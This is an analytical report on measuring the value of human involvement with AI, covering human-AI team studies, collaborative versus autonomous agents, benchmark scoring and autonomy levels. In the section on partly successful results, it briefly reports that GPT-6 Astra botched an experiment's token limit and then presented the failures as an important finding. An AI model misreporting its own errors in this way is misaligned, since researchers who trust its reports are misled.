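*At Jellyfish, Turning On AI Code Review Doubled Our PR Throughput* compares 18 of the company's developers who used an AI reviewer called Bugbot with 54 who didn't. Over 53 days in early 2026, the users completed an average of 38.2 pull requests each and the non-users 18.4. But the users' pull requests averaged 268 lines and the non-users' 1,481. Multiplying the averages gives about 10,200 lines per user and 27,300 per non-user, so the users may just have divided their work into smaller pieces. Small pull requests are easier to review, but developers can write them without an AI reviewer. Users also received a first review sooner, after 0.2 hours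 instead of 0.6, but that figure includes reviews by bots and doesn't measure working time. Jellyfish acknowledges that the two groups may have differed in other ways.

An AI reviewer saves human time when it finds faults that a person would otherwise have to find and explain, or when people trust it enough to read less. If they read every line as before and also have to assess the AI's comments, reviewing can take longer. He's company let many changes through with no human review. If a review takes 20 minutes, skipping 100 of them saves about 33 hours, but three or four additional errors would cancel out that saving if each took 10 hours to fix. Few companies would notice a change that small in their revert rate. To detect it, they could have people review a random sample of the changes that only an AI had checked and count the errors.

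## When does human involvement improve the result enough to justify its cost?

Skipping a 20-minute review makes sense if the improvement would be worth less than 20 minutes of the reviewer's time. Whether human involvement appears to help or hurt can depend on what researchers compare a person working with AI against.

### Two comparisons

Researchers can compare a human-AI pair with the person working alone, or with whichever of the two does better alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call an advantage over the person "human augmentation" and an advantage over both "human-AI synergy". Their example is an experiment in which people picked out fake hotel reviews and classified photographs of birds, with and without seeing an AI's prediction.

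| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the hotel review task, the person and AI together were 14 percentage points more accurate than the person alone but 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. A study that never tested the AI alone would have reported only the 14-point gain. On the bird task, the person and AI together were more accurate than either one alone.

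Where the law requires a human decision, the right comparison is with the person alone, since the only question is whether AI helps. Someone deciding whether to spend human time at all also needs to know how well the AI does alone. Adding a person to the AI made the result worse for the hotel reviews. For the birds, it raised accuracy from 73% to 90%. If each photograph took a person 30 seconds, that time would be well spent as long as a wrong label would otherwise take up more than about 3 minutes of people's time (0.5 minutes divided by 0.17).

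### Results across hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

The results varied with the type of task. Human-AI pairs did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better member alone when people chose from a fixed set of options, such as "fake" or "genuine", and 0.19 better when people created something, such as a text or an image. The gain on creation tasks is based on only 34 results and has a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.48, so it could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task is more certain.

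Relative ability mattered even more. Pairs outperformed the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better than the AI, but did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which would explain the bird and hotel review results.

Most of the AI in these experiments was not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. AI agents searched for the papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers.

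| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Pair compared with person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Experiments behind the second comparison | 106 | 54 |

The intervals for −0.23 and −0.35 overlap widely, so the figures don't show that pairs have become worse relative to their better member. Without the 8 experiments the researchers flagged as outliers, the 2026 figure shrinks to −0.20. The pattern has still held with newer AI, but it may not hold for the newest models, because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which usually appear long after the experiments. The agents may also have made mistakes. When an agent based on a different company's model rechecked 30 papers at each stage, it agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading, and found no errors in the extracted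 numbers.

In the 2026 analysis, human-AI pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This link is tentative because the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. Only 3 of the experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts in advance. In most of the others, the AI suggested a complete answer and the person made the final choice.

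Neither analysis can show whether the improvement over people alone was worth the time it took. Many of the earlier experiments measured only accuracy. The 2026 analysis counts faster completion as better performance and averages it with accuracy and quality, so a pair that works faster can get the same score as one that produces better work.

### Collaborative and autonomous agents on the same tasks

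Most of those experiments tested AI that offers suggestions, whereas an agent can do most of a job itself. In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) had 99 people work with a GPT-4o agent in 150 sessions, 50 for each of three tasks. Both the person and the agent could edit the shared work and send messages at any time. Afterwards, participants compared the joint result with what an autonomous agent had produced from their opening request.

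| Task | Participants who preferred the joint result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip | 86% | 76% to 96% |
| Analysing tables | 74% | 62% to 86% |
| Writing a related-work section | 66% | 53% to 79% |

These percentages probably overstate the benefit of collaboration, because participants were judging work they had helped to make and the autonomous agent saw only the opening request. One traveller told the collaborative agent partway through that the flight had to be in business class with a flat bed, which an autonomous agent would have had to guess. A more detailed opening request might have narrowed the gap, but writing it would have taken time too.

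Shao and colleagues report how satisfied participants were and how many actions they took, but these measures don't show how many minutes the better results required. The effort clearly varied, since Imai and colleagues found that equally good sessions differed by up to 70-fold in weighted tokens.

Collaboration can also keep a job from being finished. Shao and colleagues ran further tests in which GPT-4o played the user and knew preferences that the agent had to discover. Agents had to deliver a result within 30 steps, and only delivered results received quality scores. Multiplying the delivery rate by the average quality score gives an undelivered trip plan a score of zero.

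| Agent planning a trip | Delivered | Quality if delivered | Quality counting failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, autonomous | 87.3% | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o, collaborative | 73.5% | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, autonomous | 99.0% | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, collaborative | 94.1% | 0.68 | 0.64 |

With GPT-4o, collaboration improved the finished plans but produced so many fewer of them that the autonomous agent did slightly better overall. With Claude, collaboration still did better. Agents often failed because they ignored the user's messages or repeated their own actions, which newer models may do less. Real participants always got a result because they made sure the work was finished, which also takes effort.

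### When the AI leads and calls on people

*Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the AI should manage the work and ask people for help, as agents normally call on software tools. The AI split a task into parts and asked the person for judgement or creativity, information it lacked, such as personal preferences, and decisions that needed the person's authority. In the comparison version, the person led the work and asked the AI for help. Both versions used GPT-4o.

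Sixteen people planned trips and another sixteen outlined stories, each using both an AI-led and a person-led version of the system. Travel plans scored 87% for accuracy when the AI led, compared with 73% when the person did. A language model rated the AI-led stories higher, and human raters also tended to prefer them. Writers reported about 20% less mental effort when the AI led. Travel planners also reported less, but that difference could be due to chance.

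Some participants said the AI-led version freed them from managing the AI, which fits the idea that people's effort is better spent on decisions than on coordination. But every session lasted 15 minutes, so we can't tell from the study whether anyone saved time. The AI-led system also used a questionnaire that participants had filled in the day before about their abilities, their knowledge and the decisions they wanted to keep. The 15 minutes don't include that set-up time. Tang and colleagues didn't test an autonomous agent, so we don't know how much of the improvement required a person.

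### What happens when researchers time the people?

Few studies that compare collaborative and autonomous agents seem to record human time. In *HiLSVA* (Ai, Do and Wang, 2026), 12 people used agents based on GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to turn scientific data into images. Each person did one task in each of three modes. Tasks took an average of 9.8 minutes when the agents worked autonomously, 11.7 minutes when the person could give guidance, and 13.5 minutes in a mixed-initiative mode where the system also asked for feedback and learned from it.

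The differences could be due to chance. They are also differences in elapsed time, so a participant in the autonomous mode might have been free for most of the 9.8 minutes. Participants answered nearly all the questions about their images correctly, but accuracy isn't reported by mode, so we can't tell whether the extra minutes improved anything. When participants could choose a mode for a fourth task, seven of the 12 picked full autonomy and three picked mixed initiative.

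*ProSoftArena* (2026) comes closer to measuring how much effort human help takes. It tested agents on professional software, with and without an expert who could take over whenever the agent went wrong, and recorded how long the expert spent operating the computer. The table shows the results for GPT-5 in VSCode, a code editor, next to the average time experts needed to do tasks of the same level entirely by hand.

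| Tasks | Success alone | Success with takeovers | Expert's time per task | Time by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic operations | 55.6% | 100% | 16.0 s | 14.8 s |
| Tasks with several steps | 26.7% | 73.3% | 47.5 s | 83.1 s |

Takeovers raised success rates a lot, but on basic operations the expert spent slightly longer rescuing the agent than people needed to do such tasks themselves. On the longer tasks, if a person redid every remaining failure by hand, the total human time per task would be 47.5 + 0.267 × 83.1, or about 70 seconds, with takeovers and 0.733 × 83.1, or about 61 seconds, without them. Letting the agent fail and then doing the job by hand would therefore have taken less human time than rescuing it, even though the agent failed nearly three times out of four.

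This calculation is rough because the times for doing tasks by hand are averages across 13 programs, and VSCode tasks may take more or less time. It also assumes that failures do no damage and are easy to detect, as they were with the test scripts. But it leaves out the time the expert spent watching the agent. The agent needed about 20 steps for each longer task. If each step took 10 seconds, watching would add more than three minutes to a job that people finish in about a minute and a half.

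In another setup, the agent could ask for help, so nobody had to watch it. GPT-5 asked only 0.3 times per longer task, and its success rate rose from 26.7% to 33.3%. This took an average of 2.7 seconds of the expert's time. The approach could save a lot of effort if newer models are better at recognising when they're stuck.

The agents that benefit most from human help can vary with the kind of help. In *ProSoftArena*, takeovers raised the success rate of a weaker model, Qwen2.5-VL, from 6.7% to 66.7% on the longer tasks, a bigger gain than GPT-5's. *HAS-Bench* (2026) reports the opposite pattern when the help was information, feedback and permission. With such help, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 28% of the tasks it had failed alone, compared with 17% for DeepSeek-V3. One likely reason is that an expert who takes over does the difficult part, whereas an agent has to understand advice before it can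 use it.

In *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026), 20 experts using agents for office tasks met more of the requirements than autonomous agents did. This shows that the agents weren't ready to replace the experts. Without figures for experts working alone, we can't tell how much the agents contributed.

### When is it cheaper to leave the last part to people?

Li and colleagues found that firms often spend least by automating only part of a task. Their cost model relies on scaling laws, the finding that AI improves predictably with more data, computing power and larger models. The improvements get smaller as these inputs increase, so each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last.

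To estimate how much human work a given accuracy saves, they use entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The more accurate the AI, the less uncertainty people have to resolve, and the less time they need. For a yes-or-no decision in which both answers are equally likely and the AI is right with probability *a*, a simplified version is:

share of human work remaining = −*a* log₂ *a* − (1 − *a*) log₂ (1 − *a*)

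At 90% accuracy, 47% of the human work remains, and at 95%, 29% remains. Suppose a factory spends $200,000 a year on people who check parts for defects, and that an AI with 90% accuracy costs $10,000 a year, with the price quadrupling each time its error rate is halved.

| AI accuracy | AI cost | Human cost | Total | Total per factory if ten share the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
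| 90% | $10,000 | $94,000 | $104,000 | $95,000 |
| 95% | $40,000 | $57,000 | $97,000 | $61,000 |
| 97.5% | $160,000 | $34,000 | $194,000 | $50,000 |
| 98.75% | $640,000 | $19,000 | $659,000 | $83,000 |

A single factory spends the least by stopping at 95% accuracy and leaving the rest to people. Improving the AI to 97.5% would save another $23,000 in wages but cost $120,000. If ten factories share the AI, the improvement costs each of them $12,000 and becomes worthwhile. Under this model, full automation can also be the best choice when the required accuracy is cheap to reach, as can no automation when developing the AI costs more than all the labour it could save.

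Li and colleagues applied their model to 420 tasks that involve recognising things in images. They estimate that individual firms could profitably automate work worth about 11% of the pay for those tasks, mostly by automating part of a task. The share rises sharply if the whole economy shares the same systems. The best division of work could be very different with general-purpose language models, which firms can rent without paying to develop them.

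The calculation treats AI and human work as interchangeable, with AI replacing some human time and people completing the rest. In practice, people may not know which work is left for them. If the AI labels 5% of parts wrongly without indicating which ones, an inspector may have to check every part, and the work won't shrink to 29%. The calculation also assumes that people improve whatever the AI leaves unfinished, but the pairs that did worse than AI alone show that people sometimes make it worse.

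### How people can lower the quality of an AI's work

When an AI proposes an answer and a person makes the final decision, the person can correct its mistakes or spoil its correct answers. For a yes-or-no question:

accuracy of the pair = *a* × (1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*) × *c*

Here *a* is the AI's accuracy, *o* is the share of its correct answers that the person wrongly overrides, and *c* is the share of its mistakes that the person corrects. In the hotel-review experiment, the AI would get 73 of 100 reviews right. A person who corrected 8 of its 27 mistakes but overrode 12 of its correct answers would end up with 69, as the pairs did. The 8 and the 12 are illustrative, but any pair that went from 73 to 69 must have overridden four more correct answers than it corrected mistakes.

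People who accept too many of the AI's mistakes are over-relying on it, so *c* is low. Someone who accepts everything spends time without improving the AI's result. Over-reliance does more damage when the person would have done better alone. Over-reliance may explain why the consultants in the experiment Lijo analysed were less accurate with GPT-4 than without it.

Needless overrides become a bigger problem as AI improves. The person raises accuracy only if *c* / *o* is greater than *a* / (1 − *a*). With an AI that is right 73% of the time, people must be more than 2.7 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. That threshold rises to 9 times at 90% accuracy and 99 times at 99%. A reviewer who improved an older model's work could therefore make a newer model's work less accurate, even if the reviewer is just as skilled as before.

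Better AI also makes mistakes harder to notice, because they are rarer. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with a job they do badly, monitoring a process that rarely requires them to intervene. They are also expected to take over when the automation fails, although they get less and less practice at doing the work themselves.

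Approval can turn into a formality in the same way. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) cites research showing that the value of human approval depends on workload, software design, familiarity and time. It recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal, and testing them with deliberately flawed proposals that the system blocks before they can do harm. These tests would measure *c* directly. If reviewers catch almost none of the errors, the system is effectively autonomous even though the company pays people to supervise it.

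A reviewer who lowers average accuracy can still be worth the time if they catch the most serious mistakes. Suppose an AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases. Nine take people 10 minutes each to fix, and one takes 100 hours. A reviewer who catches only the serious error and introduces 20 more 10-minute ones raises the number of errors from 10 to 29, but cuts the time spent fixing them from 101.5 hours to just under 5. The review saves time overall if it takes less than about 5.8 minutes per case. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that people may be worth involving in fields such as radiology, where rare errors can have very serious consequences, even if AI is more accurate on average.

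Stronger models don't remove the need for information that only the user has, such as the traveller's wish for a flat bed. A person who supplies it early can help without being better than the AI at planning trips. The same applies to choosing which work is worth doing. *Auto-RecSys* (2026) describes agents that develop and test ideas for improving recommendation systems. Researchers choose the ideas and review the code before the agents start an expensive training run. This takes them minutes per idea, while doing the whole job by hand takes hours or days. Skipping both checks saves more time but risks wasting computing power on weaker ideas, so the team prefers to skip them only for low-risk ideas, once the system has well-tested instructions. The times are the team's own estimates from using the system, and it hasn't run a controlled comparison of working with and without the checks.

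## Should autonomy levels be scored on joint performance or on the AI alone?

AI-only performance is the success rate without human help, and joint performance is the rate that a person and an AI reach together. In *ProSoftArena*, GPT-5's AI-only performance on the longer VSCode tasks was 27%, and joint performance was 73% when an expert could take over.

Benchmarks usually measure how well an AI performs alone. In *Position*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) argue that researchers should use more "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve a task together.

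### The case for joint scores

Haupt and Brynjolfsson argue mainly that benchmarks direct research, because developers try to raise the scores that others use to compare their models. If the tests involve no people, a developer can raise its score by building a model that does the whole job, but not by making the model easier for people to work with.

Suppose one agent fixes 70 of 100 bugs alone, but its changes are hard to follow, so half an hour of a person's help per bug raises the total only to 80. Another agent fixes 60 alone, but it explains its work and asks good questions, so the same help raises its total to 95. An AI-only benchmark ranks the first agent higher, although people would get more done with the second.

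Some qualities also show only in use, so a test in which nobody asks follow-up questions or checks the output can't measure them. *AI should not be an imitation game*, the project's web page at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, mentions helpfulness, how well people can understand a model, and how well it works with someone who asks follow-up questions or needs to check its output.

Hong and colleagues give some support to the claim that benchmarks influence developers, noting that developers sometimes train AIs to do well on particular benchmarks. Joint scores are less certain to lead to more helpful AI, since customers who want to cut their wage bills would still pay for systems that replace people.

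Haupt and Brynjolfsson add that centaur evaluations can be harder and more realistic than existing tests, many of which stop distinguishing between models once the best ones answer nearly everything correctly. This is a weaker reason for involving people, because AI-only tests can also be hard and realistic. When the Remote Labor Index, an AI-only test of freelance work, came out in October 2025, the best agent successfully completed only 2.5% of the projects.

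### How a centaur evaluation would work

Before running a centaur evaluation, researchers decide who takes part, how much training they get, what the person and the AI can each see and do, and how to score the result. They might recruit crowd workers, compare models among the users of a live product, or hold a competition between human-AI teams. They could add human participants to an existing benchmark, which is easier, or design new tasks around collaboration, which could resemble real work more closely.

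The Lab describes the result with a formula borrowed from economics:

*Y* = *f*(*K*, *L*)

*Y* is the performance of the person and AI together, *K* is the AI's budget of tokens or computing power, and *L* is human time in minutes. The table shows invented success rates for two systems with the same *K*.

| Human time per task | Person without AI | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 60% | 40% |
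| 10 min | 5% | 66% | 65% |
| 30 min | 30% | 72% | 85% |
| 60 min | 60% | 76% | 92% |

The first row gives AI-only performance, where system A is far ahead. With 10 minutes of human time the systems are almost equal, and with 30 minutes system B is 13 percentage points ahead. The Lab also recommends reporting how much each extra minute adds. Between 10 and 30 minutes, that is one percentage point for system B but only 0.3 for system A. A joint score therefore means little unless the researchers also report how much human time it took.

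The Lab has no results yet from its own centaur evaluations, which are still in preparation. Collaborative Gym, which Shao and colleagues used to compare collaborative and autonomous agents, already scores people and agents together. *Measuring the Collaboration, Not the Agent* (Li and Nakahara, 2026) reports that another benchmark, CentaurEval, uses coding tasks that neither people nor language models can solve alone. Such tasks are useful for comparing how well models collaborate, but they can't show how often collaboration is worthwhile in ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks that require it.

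### The case for AI-only scores

AI-only tests are cheaper and easier to repeat. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testing a model on its software tasks takes about 1,000 runs, six for each task, and usually at least one or two weeks. If each run also needed two hours from a developer paid $100 an hour, the developers' time would cost $200,000 per model. Testing the next model would require new developers, because the first group would remember the tasks.

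Changes in an AI-only score are also easier to explain. If a new model scores 10 points higher than the old one with the same tools and tasks, the model is the likely cause. In a joint test, the people who worked with the new model might also have been more skilled than those who worked with the old one.

Tests of the AI alone also help show what a system could do unsupervised, which matters for judging its risks. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was not certain. A high score from engineers working with the model would not have shown whether it could do so, since the engineers might have supplied the abilities it lacked. But the joint score is more relevant to the risk that someone uses AI to cause harm, because that person would be there to help the AI.

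### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs built the Remote Labor Index from real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate rose from 2.5% at launch to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, about twice its figure for the older Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

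AI-only scores depend on how the testers set up the AI, though not on who the user is. For the 15.8% result, the Center gave Fable 5 up to 24 hours and $150 per project. A second agent criticised the work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The Center says this criticism improved the results, so part of the rise from 2.5% may come from the set-up rather than the model.

The index also requires human work, because people still judge every result. The Center tried replacing them with an AI judge that it had adjusted to match human verdicts on earlier AI models. The AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people had accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, where people had accepted 8.33%. In one failed project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture supposedly showed was crude. To notice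 this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software, and AI judges are still bad at that.

An automation rate of 41.3% doesn't mean clients need 41.3% less human work. The rate counts a two-hour project the same as a two-week one, and counts a rejected result as a failure even if a professional could fix it in ten minutes.

### What is a partly successful result worth?

Partial credit distinguishes near misses from total failures, but it doesn't necessarily match the work saved. In Epoch AI's tests on its own work, the best models met an average of 65% of the requirements. Hong and colleagues call this "still a failed task" because Epoch would have rejected each result or sent it back if an employee had submitted it.

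Suppose a job has 20 requirements and takes 10 hours by hand. An AI meets 13 of them, or 65%, and a person needs an hour to check the result. If we leave aside the time to write instructions, the time saved depends on what went wrong with the other seven.

| What the AI got wrong | Checking | Repair | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven small, separate details | 1 h | 3.5 h | 5.5 h |
| The seven hardest requirements | 1 h | 7 h | 2 h |
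| An early step that spoils everything after it | 1 h | 10 h | −1 h |

Both less favourable cases are realistic. Hong and colleagues warn that models may earn their points on the easier requirements. For example, models suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A researcher who didn't notice the mistake might have based further work on it.

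The average also depends on which tasks the test includes. Hong and colleagues removed a simple charting task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Keeping the task would have raised the average. Epoch could turn this AI-only test into a joint one by timing its staff as they finish the AI's outputs on the remaining tasks, then comparing that with the time they need to do the tasks from scratch. The difference would measure how much time the outputs save.

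### Time horizons

METR's time horizon expresses an AI's ability as the length of task it can complete, measured by how long a human expert takes. METR pays people to do the tasks, then fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the human time. The curve can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the AI's 50% time horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 2 hours and *b* is 1, the AI has an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task and a 20% chance of completing an 8-hour one. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete.

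A 50% success rate can also combine tasks an AI reliably completes with tasks it reliably fails. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A developer who knew which tasks were in which group could give GPT-5 the first group, do the second themselves and save a lot of checking.

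METR gives several reasons not to treat the horizon as the length of job people can hand over to AI. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. AI does substantially worse when people judge its work as a whole. The people who supplied the times were also new to the tasks. A task that took them two hours might take someone who knows the project 40 minutes, so handing it over would save that person at most 40 minutes.

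Long horizons are hard to measure because METR had few long tasks, and METR warns on its page that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. As models solve more of the tasks, the results also depend more on the method of analysis. METR (2026) found that correcting one statistical mistake shortened recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%, but had less effect on the estimates for older models.

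Equal ratios between time horizons aren't equal steps in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Progressing from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

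On the Remote Labor Index, AI's success rate doesn't fall as projects get longer. Current models can't transcribe music, which is quick for a professional, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. The Center for AI Safety therefore doesn't calculate time horizons for the index.

Some critics think that time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. For an 80% success rate, the horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. But Naam estimated these horizons from the models' scores on a general index of capabilities, so they aren't METR's measurements. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible. The comparison suggests that real work is harder for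 AI than METR's tasks, but it is weaker evidence of how much harder.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Models also designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. METR has also piloted a test that scores people and AI together.

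### Can simulated users replace real ones?

Differences between people make joint tests expensive. Suppose that people's scores with the same system have a standard deviation of 20 points, and that one system is really 5 points better than another. Researchers would need about 250 people per system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each person worked for two hours at $100 an hour, the comparison would cost about $100,000. Having everyone use both systems could reduce the number of people needed.

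But buyers also need to know how much the benefit varies between users. A system that helps experts a lot and beginners very little may have the same average benefit as one that helps everyone moderately, and a company full of beginners should choose the second. An AI-only test avoids this variation by excluding users, so it can't show buyers this difference.

A language model can play the user cheaply and at any time, and Shao and colleagues used GPT-4o this way for some of their tests. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says researchers don't yet have simulated users they widely trust. A simulated user may read every word of a long answer, while a real one skims it, gets bored or forgets to mention something important.

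The Remote Labor Index's AI judge was accurate on the older models used to adjust it, but overestimated newer ones by a factor of two to three. It still ranked the models almost correctly. Simulating users is a different task, but the same limitation might apply. Simulated users might be good enough to choose between two early versions of an agent, but not to predict how well people would do with the final one.

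Simulated users have a more basic problem, which is that the time they take doesn't show how long a person would take. Researchers can count a simulated user's 12 replies and assume that a person would need 2 minutes for each, but the 24-minute total depends on that assumption.

### Do joint scores hide human work?

A joint score can make a useless AI look good. If an expert can do a task perfectly in an hour, the same expert given an hour and a bad agent can ignore the agent and still score 100%. The Lab's design deals with this by also testing people without AI and recording human time. A leaderboard that published only the joint success rate would reward developers for relying on users to do the work.

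AI-only scores also leave out the human work of specifying the task. Each Remote Labor Index project comes with a client's brief and files, such as the measurements and site photographs for a floor plan. A test that supplies everything gives little credit to a system that is good at finding or asking for missing information.

### Five measures of collaboration

Li and Nakahara propose measuring several aspects of collaboration separately. They consider an analyst who designs charts with an agent. The agent proposes a chart, and the analyst accepts, rejects or changes it.

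| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Complementarity | Whether the pair makes less error than either the person or the AI alone |
| Intervention efficiency | How many interventions the pair needs to reach a target, and how much each one improves the result |
| Appropriate reliance | How often the analyst accepts bad proposals or rejects good ones |
| Knowledge retention | Whether the agent needs fewer corrections in later sessions |
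| Agency, trust and load | How much control, trust and mental effort the analyst reports |

Li and Nakahara tested the first four measures on data from a semiconductor production line, where the task was to find which sensors best distinguished failed production runs from successful ones. A program simulated the human analyst, and the researchers controlled how many of the important sensors the simulated analyst knew about and how readily it accepted proposals. This let them check whether the measures responded correctly to differences they had created.

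As the researchers made the simulated analyst more willing to accept proposals, it accepted more bad ones and rejected fewer good ones, and the reliance measure reflected both changes. When the agent remembered earlier corrections, the number of interventions it needed to reach the target fell from 2.18 in the first session to 0.70 in the fifth; without that memory, it rose from 1.95 to 2.47. A benchmark that starts over with each task would miss this reduction, which could be large for someone who uses the same agent every day.

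The simulated analyst and the AI together did better than either alone in 35% of the combinations of settings, and only when the analyst knew a quarter or fewer of the important sensors. Giving more weight to the charts' readability and scaling raised the share to 67%. Whether collaboration does better can therefore depend on how researchers define a good result.

Li and Nakahara don't claim that their results apply to real analysts, who may get tired, cling to their first idea or learn as they go. Their efficiency measure also counts interventions rather than minutes, which limits its use for comparing human effort.

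### One agent, a different score at each level

Feng and colleagues, who defined the five user roles from operator to observer, propose "assisted evaluation", a way to find the least user involvement an agent needs to reach a set standard. The invented figures below show how it could work for an agent on a job that takes 120 minutes by hand. The last column adds the average time to redo failures by hand, assuming that users notice every failure.

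| User's role | Success rate | Human time before any redoing | Total human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer (level 5) | 62% | 30 min | 76 min |
| Approver (level 4) | 70% | 35 min | 71 min |
| Consultant (level 3) | 88% | 45 min | 59 min |
| Collaborator (level 2) | 93% | 65 min | 73 min |
| Operator (level 1) | 95% | 95 min | 101 min |

The agent qualifies for level 5 if the standard is 60%, level 3 if it is 85%, and level 2 if it is 90%. Its level therefore depends as much on the choice of standard as on its ability. This kind of test is still more informative than a single success rate because it shows how much a user must be involved to get results of a given quality.

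The least involved role that meets a standard doesn't necessarily take the least total effort. In this example, people spend the least time overall as consultants, even though a 60% standard would let them be observers, who are less involved. The order of the roles is also only a rough guide to how much time each takes. An approver who must review 50 permission requests may be busier than a consultant who answers three good questions.

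Every row describes the same model, which can run at different autonomy levels because the level is partly a design choice. That choice changes both how much human time the agent needs and how often it succeeds, so a system that offers all five roles has a separate score for each. The agent's 93% success rate and the observer's 30 minutes come from different roles, so a company that advertised them together would be promising a combination no user could get.

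AI-only performance in this example is 62%, the success rate at level 5. That is the wrong score for someone who will use the agent as a consultant, since that person can expect 88% success and will spend 45 minutes on each task. Levels 1 to 4 should therefore be scored on both joint performance and human time. Risk assessors still need to know what the agent can do alone, even if the developer sells it only as a level 3 system, because a customer may later turn off its questions and let it run unattended.

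## How should a fair comparison be run and reported?

Scoring a system on both joint performance and human time takes an experiment that fixes one of the two and measures the other. In November 2026, METR published a pilot that did this. Every participant worked on the same research task, which was to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing AI model further on new data. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, with a budget of eight hours of active human time. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. The speed-up is the ratio of the two times:

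speed-up = 8 hours / 4.4 hours = 1.8

The same speed-up ratio can come from a large or small difference in results. Suppose, using invented running times, that the script originally takes 60 minutes to run and both groups eventually get it down to 30, one after 4.4 hours and the other after eight. At 4.4 hours, the slower group's script might take 31 minutes or 50. The speed-up is 1.8 either way, but the newer model helps much more in the second case. Researchers should therefore publish the results over time along with the ratio.

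A budget of active human time also does not limit how much the machine runs, so elapsed time and computing bills can differ greatly between the two groups.

METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its main research posts. A single task can't show how the two models compare on other work, especially because a script's running time is unusually easy to score. The ratio might be different for code that colleagues have to read and maintain.

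### Comparing two models instead of AI with no AI

Everyone in a comparison of two models can use AI, so people who refuse to work without it can still take part. The design also avoids a problem described in the LessWrong post *cyborg evals*, which argues that engineers who do a task without AI today are slower than engineers were before language models existed. In its example, a task that took 8 hours in 2024 now takes 20 without AI. If the same task takes 4 hours with AI, people have become 2 times faster since 2024, but they would become 5 times slower if their company took the tools away. A trial with a no-AI group today measures only the factor of 5.

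Expectations are also easier to manage when every participant has a capable model, because they should differ less. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running studies of how much language models help people. The experts said researchers often can't hide from participants whether they have AI, so part of a measured effect may come from what people expect AI to do.

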